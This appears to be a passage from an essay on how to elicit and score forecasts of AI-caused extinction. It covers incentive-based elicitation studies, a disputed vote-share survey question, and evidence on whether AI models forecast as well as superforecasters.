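Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and the price of oil. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by luck. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and clearly better than the third. On a second measure, which used the forecasters' whole range of estimates, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but the questions were easy to research and everyone could look up recent figures,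 which they can't do for human extinction.

A second study used a question closer to the kind the method is meant for. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but around 317,000 people had died that year by late September. The method rewarded the teams for agreeing on numbers that were much too low. Their policy rankings may still have been good, but their agreement doesn't prove it.

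For extinction, the result could depend largely on which forecasters the organiser chooses. Two teams of superforecasters might agree on a probability of one in a million, and two teams of alignment researchers on 20%, and both pairs would win their prizes.

People with private information also have a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. A large team helps with an obscure article in a foreign language, but not with evidence held inside an AI company. An Anthropic researcher who had seen something frightening would earn more by guessing what outsiders thought. Even in the Covid study, seven of the 19 people who answered a later survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

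### A share of votes is not a probability

A similar method in the first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was disputed in late 2025. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the report presented as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

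Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that these are different claims. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens, and 10% if it doesn't. Her average expected vote share is 26%, which is the best answer under the survey's squared-error rule. The most likely share is 10%. Neither number matches her 20% probability of rapid progress, and someone who sees only her answer can't recover that probability.

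At least one respondent said he had answered the simpler question about probability by mistake. Others probably did the same, so the 23% may mix answers to different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, but its researchers defended the question. They argued that experts may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but anyone can count the votes and see who predicted them well. They also trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. That is a sensible reason to ask about votes, though the survey could also have asked for each expert's own probability. The panel's later forecasts of AGI avoid part of the problem. The experts were still forecasting a vote, but they gave the probability that *most* of the panel would agree that AGI existed.

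### Does forecasting skill carry over to rare disasters?

The alternative to scoring forecasts of extinction is to trust people, or AI models, with good records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this argument for its dashboard of AI models' forecasts. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's main test. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

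Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are fair. The human forecasts were made in 2024, and the forecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually make them more accurate. The questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. In an earlier test, one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

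In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench did better than those prices. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and no forecaster had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Copying the market is a good strategy for football, but it would be a bad one for extinction because traders have a reason to push the price towards zero whatever they believe.

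The case for AI forecasters has become stronger since July. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August, including first. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had thought a year earlier that they couldn't compete. He now thinks their great advantage is speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. That advantage is smaller for questions that have no historical frequencies.

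In November, Alexander listed kinds of questions on which AI models' forecasting skill remains uncertain, and estimating the risk of extinction by 2030 involves all of them. One kind is conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if superintelligence arrives. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the models were improving but probably still behind the best superforecasters.

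The dashboard already uses conditional forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model gave a range for how capable the best AI would be in six months. Given a result near the top of that range, the models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, though nobody yet knows how reliable that figure is.

Causal questions are harder still. If catastrophe turned out to be more likely in worlds with strict AI laws, the laws might have caused it, or governments might have passed them because AI was already dangerous. Researchers at the institute are testing AI models on causal questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure the decision's effect. They can't replay the real world, and it isn't clear how much skill at predicting a game would carry over to predicting a superintelligence.

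AI progress is also on Alexander's list. Superforecasters forecast it badly in Todd's comparison, despite their skill at forecasting elections and wars. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one soon afterward.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. Most of the technical predictions held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents, but most of the predictions about politics and culture did not. Whether governments stop AI development before 2030 is a political question, so Kokotajlo's good technical record is a much better reason to trust his dates for when AI capabilities will arrive than to trust his view of what governments will do.
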